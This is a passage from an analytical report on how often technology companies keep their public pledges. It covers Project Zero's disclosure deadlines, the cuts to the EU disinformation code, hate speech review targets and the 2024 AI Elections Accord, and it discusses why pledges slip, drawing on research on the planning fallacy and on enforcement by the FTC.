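Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. When it finds one, it tells the company responsible, which then has 90 days to release a fix. A company that expects to finish shortly after the deadline can ask for a 14-day grace period. If the time runs out without a fix, the team publishes the details, which attackers can also read.

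These deadlines show how often companies meet a date when someone else sets it and missing it has an automatic consequence, though they aren't pledges because the companies never agreed to them. In an early count, Google (2015) found that companies had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days. The count excluded flaws that companies had not yet fixed. Adobe had fixed all 37 flaws in its Flash software on time.

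Schoen (2022), a member of the team, published a fuller count of flaws that it reported from 2019 to 2021 and that companies had since fixed:

| Company or project | Flaws fixed | Within 90 days | In the grace period | Later | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 (87%) | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 (76%) | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 (95%) | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 (96%) | 0 | 1 | 25 |
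| Adobe | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 | 0 | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 | 0 | 46 |
| Samsung | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 | 0 | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 (43%) | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| All others | 55 | 48 (87%) | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Total | 346 | 294 (85%) | 34 | 18 | 61 |

The total again comes to 85 percent within 90 days, or 95 percent with the grace period. Both figures are somewhat too high as success rates, because the table leaves out 14 flaws that companies declined to fix and 8 that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Including these 22 lowers the on-time share from 85 to 80 percent (294 of 368). Some of the 14 may not have needed a fix, so the true rate is probably between 80 and 85 percent.

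The differences between companies are less reliable than the total. Oracle has the worst record, but it is based on only seven flaws. Microsoft's is based on 80, and Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slow and used the grace period so often because it releases security updates monthly. A fix that just misses one release has to wait for the next. Release schedules also matter for browsers. For 75 flaws in three browsers whose code is public, developers took an average of 9 days to write and post a fix, and another 37 to get it to users.

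The average time companies took to fix a flaw also fell, from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Companies missed the final deadline, including any grace period, 17 times in the first two years combined but only once in 2021. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days hardly changed, at about 85 percent in 2019 and 2020 and 84 percent in 2021, but companies used the grace period for 14 percent of the 2021 flaws, up from about 9 percent before. So the improvement was mainly in the slowest cases, which companies now finished in the extra two weeks. The 2021 figures may look slightly better than they should, since some of the flaws still unfixed when Schoen counted could date from that year.

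Project Zero has since made its deadlines easier for outsiders to follow. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) reports that the team kept its 90-day rule. Since July 2025, however, within a week of reporting a flaw, it has also published the names of the company and product and the date the deadline expires. Anyone can now list the deadlines before knowing which ones companies will meet.

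### Comparing Microsoft's two records

Microsoft is the best company to compare because it faced both outside deadlines and its own. It fixed 76 of the 80 flaws in Schoen's table within Project Zero's limit of 104 days. In 2019, it gave itself about 13 months to end basic authentication and took more than 39. Microsoft can evidently meet deadlines, at least for jobs the size of a security fix.

The threat of publication does not explain the whole difference. Microsoft can fix a flaw mostly by changing its own code, but to end basic authentication without cutting people off from their email, it needed customers, app developers and printer manufacturers to make changes too. Measuring the overrun as a proportion of the planned time adjusts for the size of a job, but not for how much of it depends on other people.

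Google also chose the 90-day limit to be realistic. In 2015 it called the limit a middle-of-the-road figure that suited the state of the industry, so a high success rate is partly due to a deadline that most companies could meet. Microsoft could also have set an achievable deadline in 2019 by allowing three years.

Schoen also cautions that companies may treat Project Zero's reports differently from other people's. They know the team will publish, and they trust its reports to be accurate. Either could make them act faster. Separating these effects would require comparing similar flaws reported by equally trusted researchers, some with a deadline and some without, but Schoen's figures include no flaws without a deadline. The figures are good evidence that companies usually meet a short outside deadline for a job within their control, but they don't show whether Microsoft would have met its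 email deadline if an outsider had enforced it.

### The scores

The table scores the first signers of CISA's pledge only on whether they published a progress report, since outsiders can't judge whether they made a good-faith effort. It leaves out Project Zero's deadlines because they were not pledges.

| Pledge | Announced | First deadline | What happened | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
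| First 68 CISA signers: report progress within a year | 8 May 2024 | 8 May 2025 | At least 6 had reported by June 2025 | Unknown for the rest | Kept on time by at least 6; no outcome reported for up to 62 |
| Microsoft: end basic authentication in Exchange Online, except SMTP AUTH | 20 September 2019 | 13 October 2020 | Finished in early 2023 | About 27 months | Kept late |
| Microsoft: end basic authentication for SMTP AUTH | 15 April 2024 | September 2025 | Postponed twice, with no date for permanent removal | At least 21 months | Open, but can no longer be kept on time |

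The 68 signers share a row because they all signed the same text. Counted separately, they would make up 68 of the 70 pledges in the table, and the table's success rate could be anywhere from 9 percent to nearly 100 percent. The two Microsoft pledges aren't independent either, since both are about retiring the same technology. The second covers the part Microsoft had put off because it was the hardest.

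## Content policy pledges and their outcomes

In 2022, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter promised to take dozens of specific steps against false information on their services in the European Union. By the end of January 2025, Twitter had left the agreement and the other four had cut their lists of steps by 31 percent, months before the agreement gained legal weight. Companies have done better with a narrower promise, to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. As a group, they missed that target in the first test, in 2016, but have met it in every published test since.

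Most promises about content have no completion date. A company can fulfill a pledge to delete old voice recordings once and for all, but it has to enforce a ban on false election claims every day and can repeal the ban at any time. Such a promise can fail because the company never creates the promised rule or system, doesn't enforce the rule, or later repeals it. Repeals are the easiest to spot, since there is usually an announcement or a changed document. Weak enforcement can go unnoticed for years unless someone outside the company tests it.

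### The EU's disinformation code

Platform companies and advertising associations signed the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The code was voluntary, and outsiders could barely check whether signatories followed it. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, list the faults reviewers found in it, including vague commitments, no measurable objectives and no independent check on what companies claimed.

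A stronger version followed on 16 June 2022 with 34 signatories, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the code's own Transparency Centre. Its 44 commitments contain 128 measures, most of which call for specific information in regular reports. Commitment 27, for example, is to share data with researchers through an independent body that vets them. Its four measures are to help set up the body, help fund it, share data through it, and run pilot projects in the meantime. Signatories choose which measures to accept, and the largest platforms agreed to report on theirs every six months.

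Mündges and Park graded the platforms' first reports, which came out in early 2023 and ran to 859 pages. The average grade was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The reports lacked some of the written information for 55 percent of the measures that called for it, and some of the data for 64 percent. Instagram, for example, described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time where the code called for a description of tools that teach media literacy.

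Twitter's report got the lowest grade on every measure, and many of its sections were empty. The company left the code a few months later.

These grades measure reporting, and a company could do good work and describe it badly. Botan and Meyer (2025) wrote *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network. Their team also checked four companies' reports for January to June 2024 against outside evidence where it could find any, and rated each company on eight commitments. Of the 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft got a low rating on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer cautioned that its services carry different risks from the others'.

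They also surveyed 91 experts, who sometimes disagreed with the ratings. For instance, TikTok rated high on giving researchers access to data, but the experts called its support for research poor. One likely reason is that TikTok documented its application process well, but researchers found the process too complicated.

### Cuts before the code gained legal weight

On 1 July 2025 the voluntary code on disinformation became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that independent auditors now check every year whether large platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. Platforms can still refuse a commitment, but they have to show that their alternative works at least as well, and refusing without a valid explanation can count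 against them under the law.

The companies could revise their lists before this happened, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has also signed the code, compared them with the 2022 lists. *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) reported a fall from 855 measures to 586. The nonprofit later corrected its figures, which now add up to a fall from 845 to 581. The count covers 11 services separately, so one decision by Google about Search, YouTube and its advertising business can count three times.

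| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| Total | | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Measures on fact-checking fell the most, from 73 to 26. Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing withdrew from all of them. TikTok kept some on the condition that similar services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of its own, but said it would keep assessing whether they should apply to Facebook and Instagram.

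All four companies withdrew from Commitment 27, on an independent body for vetting researchers. The body is the clearest case of a promised system that nobody built. Two years after the signing, Botan and Meyer found little more than references to pilot projects.

YouTube's promise to use fact-checkers' work is harder to classify. *The Great Retreat* (2026), by Europe's network of fact-checking organizations (EFCSN), calls the promise symbolic at best, because YouTube pointed to its work in Indonesia and did little or nothing in Europe. Botan and Meyer, however, gave Google a high rating for building fact-checks into its services. Both assessments could be right, because Botan and Meyer rated YouTube together with Search, which displayed fact-checks in a special box.

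Poor performance didn't reliably predict which commitments a company would abandon. Microsoft had the worst ratings and made the deepest cuts, but Google withdrew from the two fact-checking commitments on which it had received high ratings. TikTok had the best ratings overall but cut a larger share of its commitments than Google or Meta.

### The companies' reasons

Google told the Commission that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search and YouTube, and that it offered users other ways to judge accuracy, which it didn't list. LinkedIn said that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks. But Democracy Reporting International points out that LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its risk assessment for 2024, and had named outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

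TikTok and Google's advertising business withdrew from every measure on political ads because they ban such ads. Withdrawing makes sense for measures like labeling political ads, but the companies still need to enforce their bans. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a different reason in September 2025, when it told the House Judiciary Committee that the Digital Services Act could threaten freedom of expression. It also said that YouTube would not let fact-checkers label posts or act on them. EFCSN sees this as an attempt to please the new US administration. EFCSN's members have a stake in the matter, since Google and Meta have funded fact-checking.

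The free-expression argument has some merit, because platforms do remove legitimate posts. TikTok reported that users in the EU won 83.1 percent of their appeals against removals under its election rules in the first half of 2025. The error rate for all removals is probably much lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, but the figure still suggests many mistakes. Fact-checking usually restricts speech less than removal does. Meta leaves a fact-checked post up with a label, though it also shows the post to fewer people.

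However, concern for free expression can't explain most of the cuts. Only 47 of the 264 measures cut were about fact-checking. Another 43 were about supporting researchers, and studying a platform's data doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

The prospect of audits probably mattered more. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from measures on media literacy and safe design, arguing that those terms were too vague. But legal weight alone didn't drive companies away. The EU's code on hate speech came under the same law on 20 January 2025, also with yearly audits for the largest platforms. The companies had asked for this themselves, which Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* called a paradox. They may have accepted it because the hate speech code deals with illegal posts and has one main numerical target, which they were already meeting.

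Meta later went further, replacing its US fact-checking program in 2025 with Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. According to EFCSN, Meta said that 900 notes became visible in the first six months, while over a similar period it put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a single fact-check can lead to labels on many posts. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (September 2026) reported that Meta had begun testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's EU fact-checking program was still running in March 2026, according to EFCSN.

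Google announced in June 2025 that Search would stop showing its fact-check box, which it said people seldom used. It had earlier reported showing fact-checks this way more than 120 million times in the EU in six months, though that may be a tiny share of all searches. Google also decided not to renew its support for a European media fund, to which it had committed 25 million euros over five years. This decision doesn't count as a repeal, because letting a fixed-term promise run out doesn't break it.

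### Promises for the 2020 US election

Content pledges about an election have a natural deadline. Before the US presidential vote on 3 November 2020, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube promised to add labels saying that officials were still counting votes. They also promised to label or remove certain false claims, including premature claims of victory. Facebook and Google said they would suspend political ads around election day.

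The Markup's *How Tech Companies' Election Promises Have Held Up* (2020) checked these promises two days after the vote. It found that the general labels had appeared as promised and that there had been no prominent incidents involving political ads. The Markup is a newsroom that investigates technology companies, so it had good reason to report any failures. But the article was published before the count was over, so it doesn't cover how the platforms behaved in the weeks that followed.

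The companies' handling of individual posts was less consistent. Twitter labeled a post by Eric Trump that falsely claimed victory in Pennsylvania, but only after more than 20 minutes and about 14,000 shares. Twitter hadn't promised to act within a set time, so it still kept its pledge as worded. Facebook had planned to label false claims of victory only if they were about the whole country. When the Trump campaign claimed victory in Pennsylvania, Facebook extended the rule to individual states. This strengthened the pledge, although changing it during the count looks improvised.

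YouTube left up a One America News Network video that claimed Trump had won, but removed the ads from it. YouTube said its rules covered false information about how to vote and claims that could discourage voting, and the video contained neither. The decision followed YouTube's rules, which did not require it to remove a false claim of victory.

The platforms' use of general labels can be scored, because anyone who opened the apps that night could see them, but their labeling of individual posts can't, because nobody counted the posts they should have labeled but didn't.

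### The 2024 AI Elections Accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The signers made eight commitments:

- develop technology to prevent such content or show where it came from
- assess the election risks of their AI models
- detect deceptive content on their platforms
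- respond to it, for example with labels
- share methods and tools with one another
- tell the public about their policies
- work with civil society groups and outside experts
- help educate the public

Like the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the accord had no penalties. It also had no agreed measures of progress and gave no outside group the right to check.

*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined what the signers reported on three occasions when they could account for their work. In May 2024, Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signers, and 23 of the 27 (85 percent) gave him some information. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website that September. When the Brennan Center asked all 27 in December, 12 replied. Six companies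 responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The senator got nearly twice as many replies as the Brennan Center, which suggests companies report more readily to someone with power over them. But his letter came first, and some signers may have felt they had already answered.

In their replies, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, and some answers had little substance. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't describe anything they had done. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, so even its better ratings show only that a company answered fully.

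The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the companies kept their promises, because harm may have been limited for other reasons, such as campaigns using deepfakes less than people feared.

### The 24-hour target for hate speech

On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and other companies joined later. The companies promised to review most valid reports of illegal posts in less than 24 hours and to remove the posts if necessary. The Commission and the companies also agreed to test regularly whether this promise was being kept (European Commission, 2016).

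In each test, civil society groups and public bodies report posts that they consider illegal under national law and record how the companies respond. In the 2022 test, 36 organizations sent 3,634 notifications over about six weeks. The first four figures below come from the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, the next three from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), and the last from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

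| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% |
| May 2017 | 51.4% |
| January 2018 | 81.6% |
| February 2019 | 88.9% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% |
| October 2021 | 81% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 57.7% |

The companies as a group missed the target in the first test and barely met it in the second. Even then, YouTube (42.6 percent) and Twitter (39 percent) fell short. By the third test, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were each above 60 percent.

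A target of more than half also hides large declines. Every company still met it in 2022, although overall performance had become much worse since 2020. Twitter's share fell from 82 percent in 2021 to 54.3 percent in 2022. Elon Musk's dismissal of many of the company's content moderators, which PBS's *Twitter, other tech companies slip on removing hate speech, EU review says* reports alongside the fall, can't have caused it, because the test ended in May 2022 and Musk bought Twitter that October. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube also slowed down in the same test, and only TikTok improved.

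No test results came out between November 2022 and April 2026. In *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the Commission warns against comparing the latest result with earlier ones because the test used a different method. All of the five platforms that received notifications, except X, disputed a significant share of cases or classed them as errors. Many of the errors apparently arose because testers used the wrong reporting channels. TikTok, for instance, received 362 notifications, of which 241 counted as valid.

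Ordinary users may get slower service than the official tests suggest. digiQ, a Slovak group that takes part in the tests, ran its own monitoring in 2025. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed more than 85 percent of the illegal posts that digiQ reported through channels reserved for expert organizations. When digiQ used the channel open to everyone, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a post. The official target misses this enforcement failure because the revised pledge covers only notifications from the designated testers. TikTok assessed posts in a median of half an hour but left most of them up. The 24-hour target measures how fast a company decides, so a company can meet it even if its decisions are bad.

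### Meta and its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews the company's decisions about individual posts. Its rulings are binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. But Meta can reject the board's broader recommendations about the rules, so a recommendation becomes a promise only if Meta accepts it.

The Oversight Board made 317 recommendations to Meta from 2021 through its report on 2024. About 235 of them (74 percent) are implemented, in progress or things Meta says it already does, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. The share that led Meta to complete a change must be lower, because the 74 percent includes unfinished work and practices that Meta says it already had.

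The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts a recommendation as implemented only when Meta provides proof, which makes its evidence better than the Brennan Center's in one respect. By that standard, Meta accepted and implemented many more recommendations than it turned down in every quarter of 2024. One of those it implemented was to label content made or altered with AI. Meta funds the Board, which gives the Board some interest in showing that the arrangement works, but the proof requirement makes its count more credible than a company's word.

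Meta and the Board agreed to replace quarterly progress reports with two a year (Meta, 2025). Meta's wider reports on how it enforces its content rules moved to the same schedule in 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that change to the timing of reports required under the Digital Services Act. The explanation is reasonable, but outsiders may now wait up to six months to learn that an accepted recommendation has stalled.

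### The scores

Only three of the pledges below had a deadline, so only they can count toward an on-time rate. The hate speech code had no separate start date, so the table lists its target as effective from the day of signing. The other three pledges were standing promises, and the table includes them because excluding them would leave out every repeal. The table omits the Oversight Board's recommendations because each would need its own row, with the date Meta accepted it.

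| Pledge | Announced | First deadline | What happened | Outcome | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signers of the hate speech code: review most notifications within 24 hours | 31 May 2016 | Immediate | 40% in the first test; more than half in every published test from May 2017 | Kept late | Not enforced at first |
| Facebook, Twitter and YouTube: label US election results as incomplete | Before the 2020 election | 3 November 2020 | Labels appeared | Kept on time | None |
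| 27 signers of the AI Elections Accord: carry out eight commitments | February 2024 | The 2024 elections | 23 answered a senator; nobody verified their claims | No outcome reported for most | Unknown |
| Twitter: EU disinformation code | June 2022 | None | Filed a largely empty report, then left in May 2023 | Dropped | Not enforced, then repealed |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok: measures accepted under the same code | 2022 | None | Cut from 845 to 581 in January 2025 | Narrowed | Mostly repealed |
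| The same four: independent body to vet researchers, under the same code | 2022 | None | Pilot projects only; all four withdrew in January 2025 | Dropped | Never built |

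## Why pledges slip, shrink or disappear

Technology companies fail to keep dated pledges for at least six reasons. They may set the date too early, depend on people outside the company, or find that keeping the promise would cost them revenue. The pressure behind the promise may fade, new leaders or governments may want something else, and vague wording may let a company deliver less than people expected. In the cases so far, early dates and reliance on outsiders mostly made pledges late, while the other causes more often led companies to narrow or drop them. Several causes usually applied at once, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

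### Optimistic scheduling

People who plan their own work tend to imagine it going smoothly. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 university students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. Those who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent of the students met their best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met even that date.

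The students did much better with deadlines that other people had set. In a second study, 80.6 percent of the 62 students whose school project had an outside deadline met it, but only 38.7 percent finished by the date they had predicted. The deadlines allowed more time, 12.9 days on average against a predicted 5.9, but they also influenced when students did the work. In a later experiment, students randomly given one week to complete a one-hour computer exercise finished after 4.3 days on average, while those given two weeks took 9.1.

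A company's pledged date is more like a student's own prediction than a teacher's deadline, unless someone outside the company enforces it. Microsoft, for example, usually met Project Zero's deadlines but missed its own for email logins. The computer exercise also suggests that postponing a deadline can slow the work.

To find out why the predictions were so optimistic, Buehler and colleagues asked another group of students to think aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 percent about what might go wrong, and 1 percent about past problems. Reminding students of their past was not enough to correct the optimism. In the computer experiment, 29 percent of students with no reminder met their predictions, compared with 38 percent of those who first recalled how they had done on similar assignments, and the difference was not statistically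 significant. The figure rose to 60 percent among students who also had to describe how the current exercise could follow their usual pattern. These students were no longer too optimistic on average, but their predictions were still off by about two days, as in the other groups, because more of them now finished earlier than they had predicted.

Students who finished late also tended to blame causes that were temporary and specific to that task, which made the delay seem irrelevant to the next prediction. Companies often explain their delays in similar terms. Microsoft blamed its first email delay on the pandemic, and Google tied each postponement of its cookie removal to circumstances at the time. Even when such explanations are true, they can be a poor reason to trust the next date.

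Facebook's Clear History tool, which took about 21 months instead of "a few", is the clearest earlier example of optimistic scheduling. A company that makes this kind of mistake usually keeps its pledge late, because it still wants to deliver.

Students working alone on small tasks are an imperfect model for a large company. But Buehler and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. They also point out that promoters of big construction projects may deliberately give optimistic dates to win approval. A technology company could do the same for good publicity, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from an honest mistake.

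### Dependence on outsiders

A company can schedule its own work well and still miss a deadline if other people also have to act. Microsoft could have switched off its old email login on the promised date, but it chose to wait for customers who weren't ready. A delay like this is partly the company's choice, because it could meet the deadline and leave outsiders to deal with the disruption.

Dependence on outsiders usually only delays a pledge, because the outsiders eventually adapt or the company goes ahead without them. A company is more likely to drop the pledge if it can't deliver without their cooperation. Needing that cooperation was part of Google's difficulty with third-party cookies.

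### Conflict with revenue

Keeping a promise can reduce a company's income. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop letting outside developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps. It separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue until April 2015. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019) alleged that Facebook kept sharing such data until at least June 2018, more than three years after the cut-off.

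The FTC also alleged that Facebook enforced its developer rules inconsistently, often depending on whether Facebook benefited financially. Facebook settled the case, so no court ruled on these claims. If they are accurate, Facebook kept its promise late, and revenue is a likely reason. Facebook had less need to wait for others than Microsoft did because it controlled access to the data. Still, some developers may have needed time to rebuild their apps.

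When keeping a pledge would permanently reduce a company's income, the company has a reason never to keep it. Google dropped its cookie pledge soon after tests pointed to lower advertising income. It could instead have made a smaller change that protected most of that income, which would have counted as narrowing the pledge.

### Fading pressure and time inconsistency

Companies often make promises under pressure. Facebook announced Clear History weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. A promise can bring immediate benefits, such as better publicity or less demand for regulation, but most of the burden of keeping it comes later.

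The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analyzed a general form of this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004) explains that a policy can be the best one to announce, because it influences what people expect, but may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on those expectations. For example, a government can promise a tax cut to attract investment, then withdraw it after companies have invested. This can happen even if the promise was sincere and the government's goals haven't changed.

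A company is in a similar position when its promise comes due, because it has already received most of the benefit of making it. From then on, it has a financial reason to keep the promise only if:

C < L + R + M

C is the remaining cost of delivery, including lost revenue, minus any benefit the company gets from the finished work. L is the expected legal cost of breaking the promise. R is the damage to the company's reputation with the public, officials and its own staff, and M is the commercial cost, such as lost customers. The benefit of the original announcement is left out because the company keeps it whether or not it delivers.

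Suppose a company promises during a scandal to stop selling location data within two years. The announcement persuades customers worth $150 million to stay, and the company expects delivery to cost $80 million. At that point, breaking the promise would cost it $120 million:

- $10 million in expected legal costs, from a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty
- $70 million in damage to its reputation
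- $40 million in lost business

Delivery is cheaper, so the company can sincerely intend to keep its word. Two years later, the public has lost interest. The legal cost is still $10 million, but the reputational cost has fallen to $20 million and the commercial cost to $15 million. Breaking the promise now costs $45 million, which is less than the $80 million cost of delivery. The company might also consider a smaller version:

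| Choice at the deadline | Cost of delivery | Cost of breaking the promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling the data everywhere | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| Stop selling it in Europe only | $30 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Drop the promise | $0 | $45 million | $45 million |

Narrowing the pledge is the cheapest choice here because it avoids most of the remaining criticism at less than half the cost of full delivery. A company could also break its promise even if the public stayed just as interested. For example, if the cost of full delivery had risen to $130 million while breaking the promise still cost $120 million, breaking it would have been cheaper.

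Companies rarely know these figures, and some managers keep promises because they think they should. The inequality is still useful because it shows what would have to change for a company to keep an expensive promise.

No earlier case isolates the effect of fading pressure. Facebook released Clear History almost two years after the scandal, but the FTC had fined the company only six months before the release, so the pressure may not have faded much.

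### Changes of leadership or politics

A new chief executive may lose little by abandoning a predecessor's promises and can blame the predecessor for the old policy, so companies often drop pledges openly after a change of leadership. Twitter, for example, left the EU's disinformation code about seven months after Elon Musk bought the company.

Companies can also back away from a promise when a change of government makes it less popular with the people in power. Europe's fact-checking network gave this explanation for Google's retreat from fact-checking.

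Politics can also change the legal consequences of breaking a promise, even if the law stays the same. The FTC had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the agency set this order aside after the change of administration, concluding that its complaint had not established a violation and that the order would burden AI innovation. The agency still polices AI companies' claims, however. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* describes its case against Workado, which settled allegations that it had misled customers about how well its AI product worked.

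### Vague wording

A company that makes a vague pledge can deliver very little without breaking it. Signers of the US government's software security pledge, for example, promised only a good-faith effort. Companies that make such pledges usually deliver less than the public expected, or leave no outcome that anyone can score.

A company can have honest reasons for wording a pledge vaguely. Vague wording makes it easier for many companies to sign the same text, and a company may not yet know what it can achieve. But it also makes failure less damaging, since critics struggle to prove that the company broke a promise.

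### The legal cost of a broken promise

In the United States, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) defines a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The agency lists failure to perform promised services as one example. It presumes that explicit claims matter to consumers and also treats safety claims as important. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary people would not take seriously.

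A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to be vague. The law is also hard to apply to some dated pledges. A company that sincerely expected to meet its date, and announced the delay in advance, may not have misled anyone. A promise made to governments or researchers may never have influenced a consumer's choice. The law firm Kelley Drye nonetheless argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (July 2023) that the FTC could enforce the commitments AI companies had just made to the White House.

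A first broken promise often costs a company no money. The FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek a penalty for each violation of that order. FTC (2025) lists some narrower grounds for a penalty, such as violating one of the agency's formal rules. A guide from IAPP (2017), an association of privacy professionals, quotes legal scholars who found that companies in most FTC privacy cases paid nothing.

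According to FTC (2012), Google told Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide email, but broke that promise when it launched a social network called Buzz. This led to a 2011 order requiring privacy protections. The FTC says Google then told users of Apple's Safari browser that they would not receive a certain advertising cookie, but placed it on their computers anyway. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for violating the order, the agency's largest penalty of that kind at the time. The FTC's chairman said that companies that broke such orders would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". The announcement did not estimate Google's cost of compliance, so outsiders can't check whether this was true.

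Facebook's 2019 penalty was much larger, at $5 billion, or about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. Facebook paid it to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order, including by sharing data about users' friends. The new order also requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy program, and he faces personal civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. Without personal liability, the person who makes the decision has less to lose and might leave shareholders to pay.

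Consumer Reports (2019) said even this settlement was not enough to make a real difference. Part of the problem is delay, because a penalty that may come seven years after an order has less influence than a prompt one on a manager deciding whether to meet a deadline this year.

In the location data example, suppose an order made the $100 million penalty 60 percent likely if the company dropped or narrowed its promise. Dropping the promise would then cost $95 million and narrowing it at least $90 million, so keeping it in full, for $80 million, would be cheapest.

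A penalty works only if the company can't withdraw before it applies. Four large companies withdrew from parts of the EU's disinformation code before audits began. Publicity can also hurt a company that breaks a promise, even without a fine, as it does with Project Zero's deadlines.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies tried to improve their behavior without penalties. Their trade association created the Responsible Care program in 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. All association members had to adopt the program, which included more than 100 recommended practices.

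The chemical industry's Responsible Care program required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) noted that a company could meet one requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the industry association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

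King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that facilities had to file with the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the gap was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies. The stricter analysis rested on limited evidence because few companies joined or left the program during the study. The results give no sign that membership made companies improve faster, but they don't firmly establish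 that it made them worse.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After the program started, members improved at about the same rate as before, while non-members began improving faster, perhaps because the program drew public attention to them. The program also covered more than emissions, so members may have made progress elsewhere.

King and Lenox contrasted the program with a US nuclear industry program that another researcher had judged highly successful. That industry's association twice passed its own safety assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat of such action probably helped, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so penalties may not explain the whole difference.

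The chemical industry began requiring independent certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible effect on emissions, on average, across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. Independent checks can reveal that a company has failed, but the failure must also have consequences for the company. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, argues that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

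### Separating the causes

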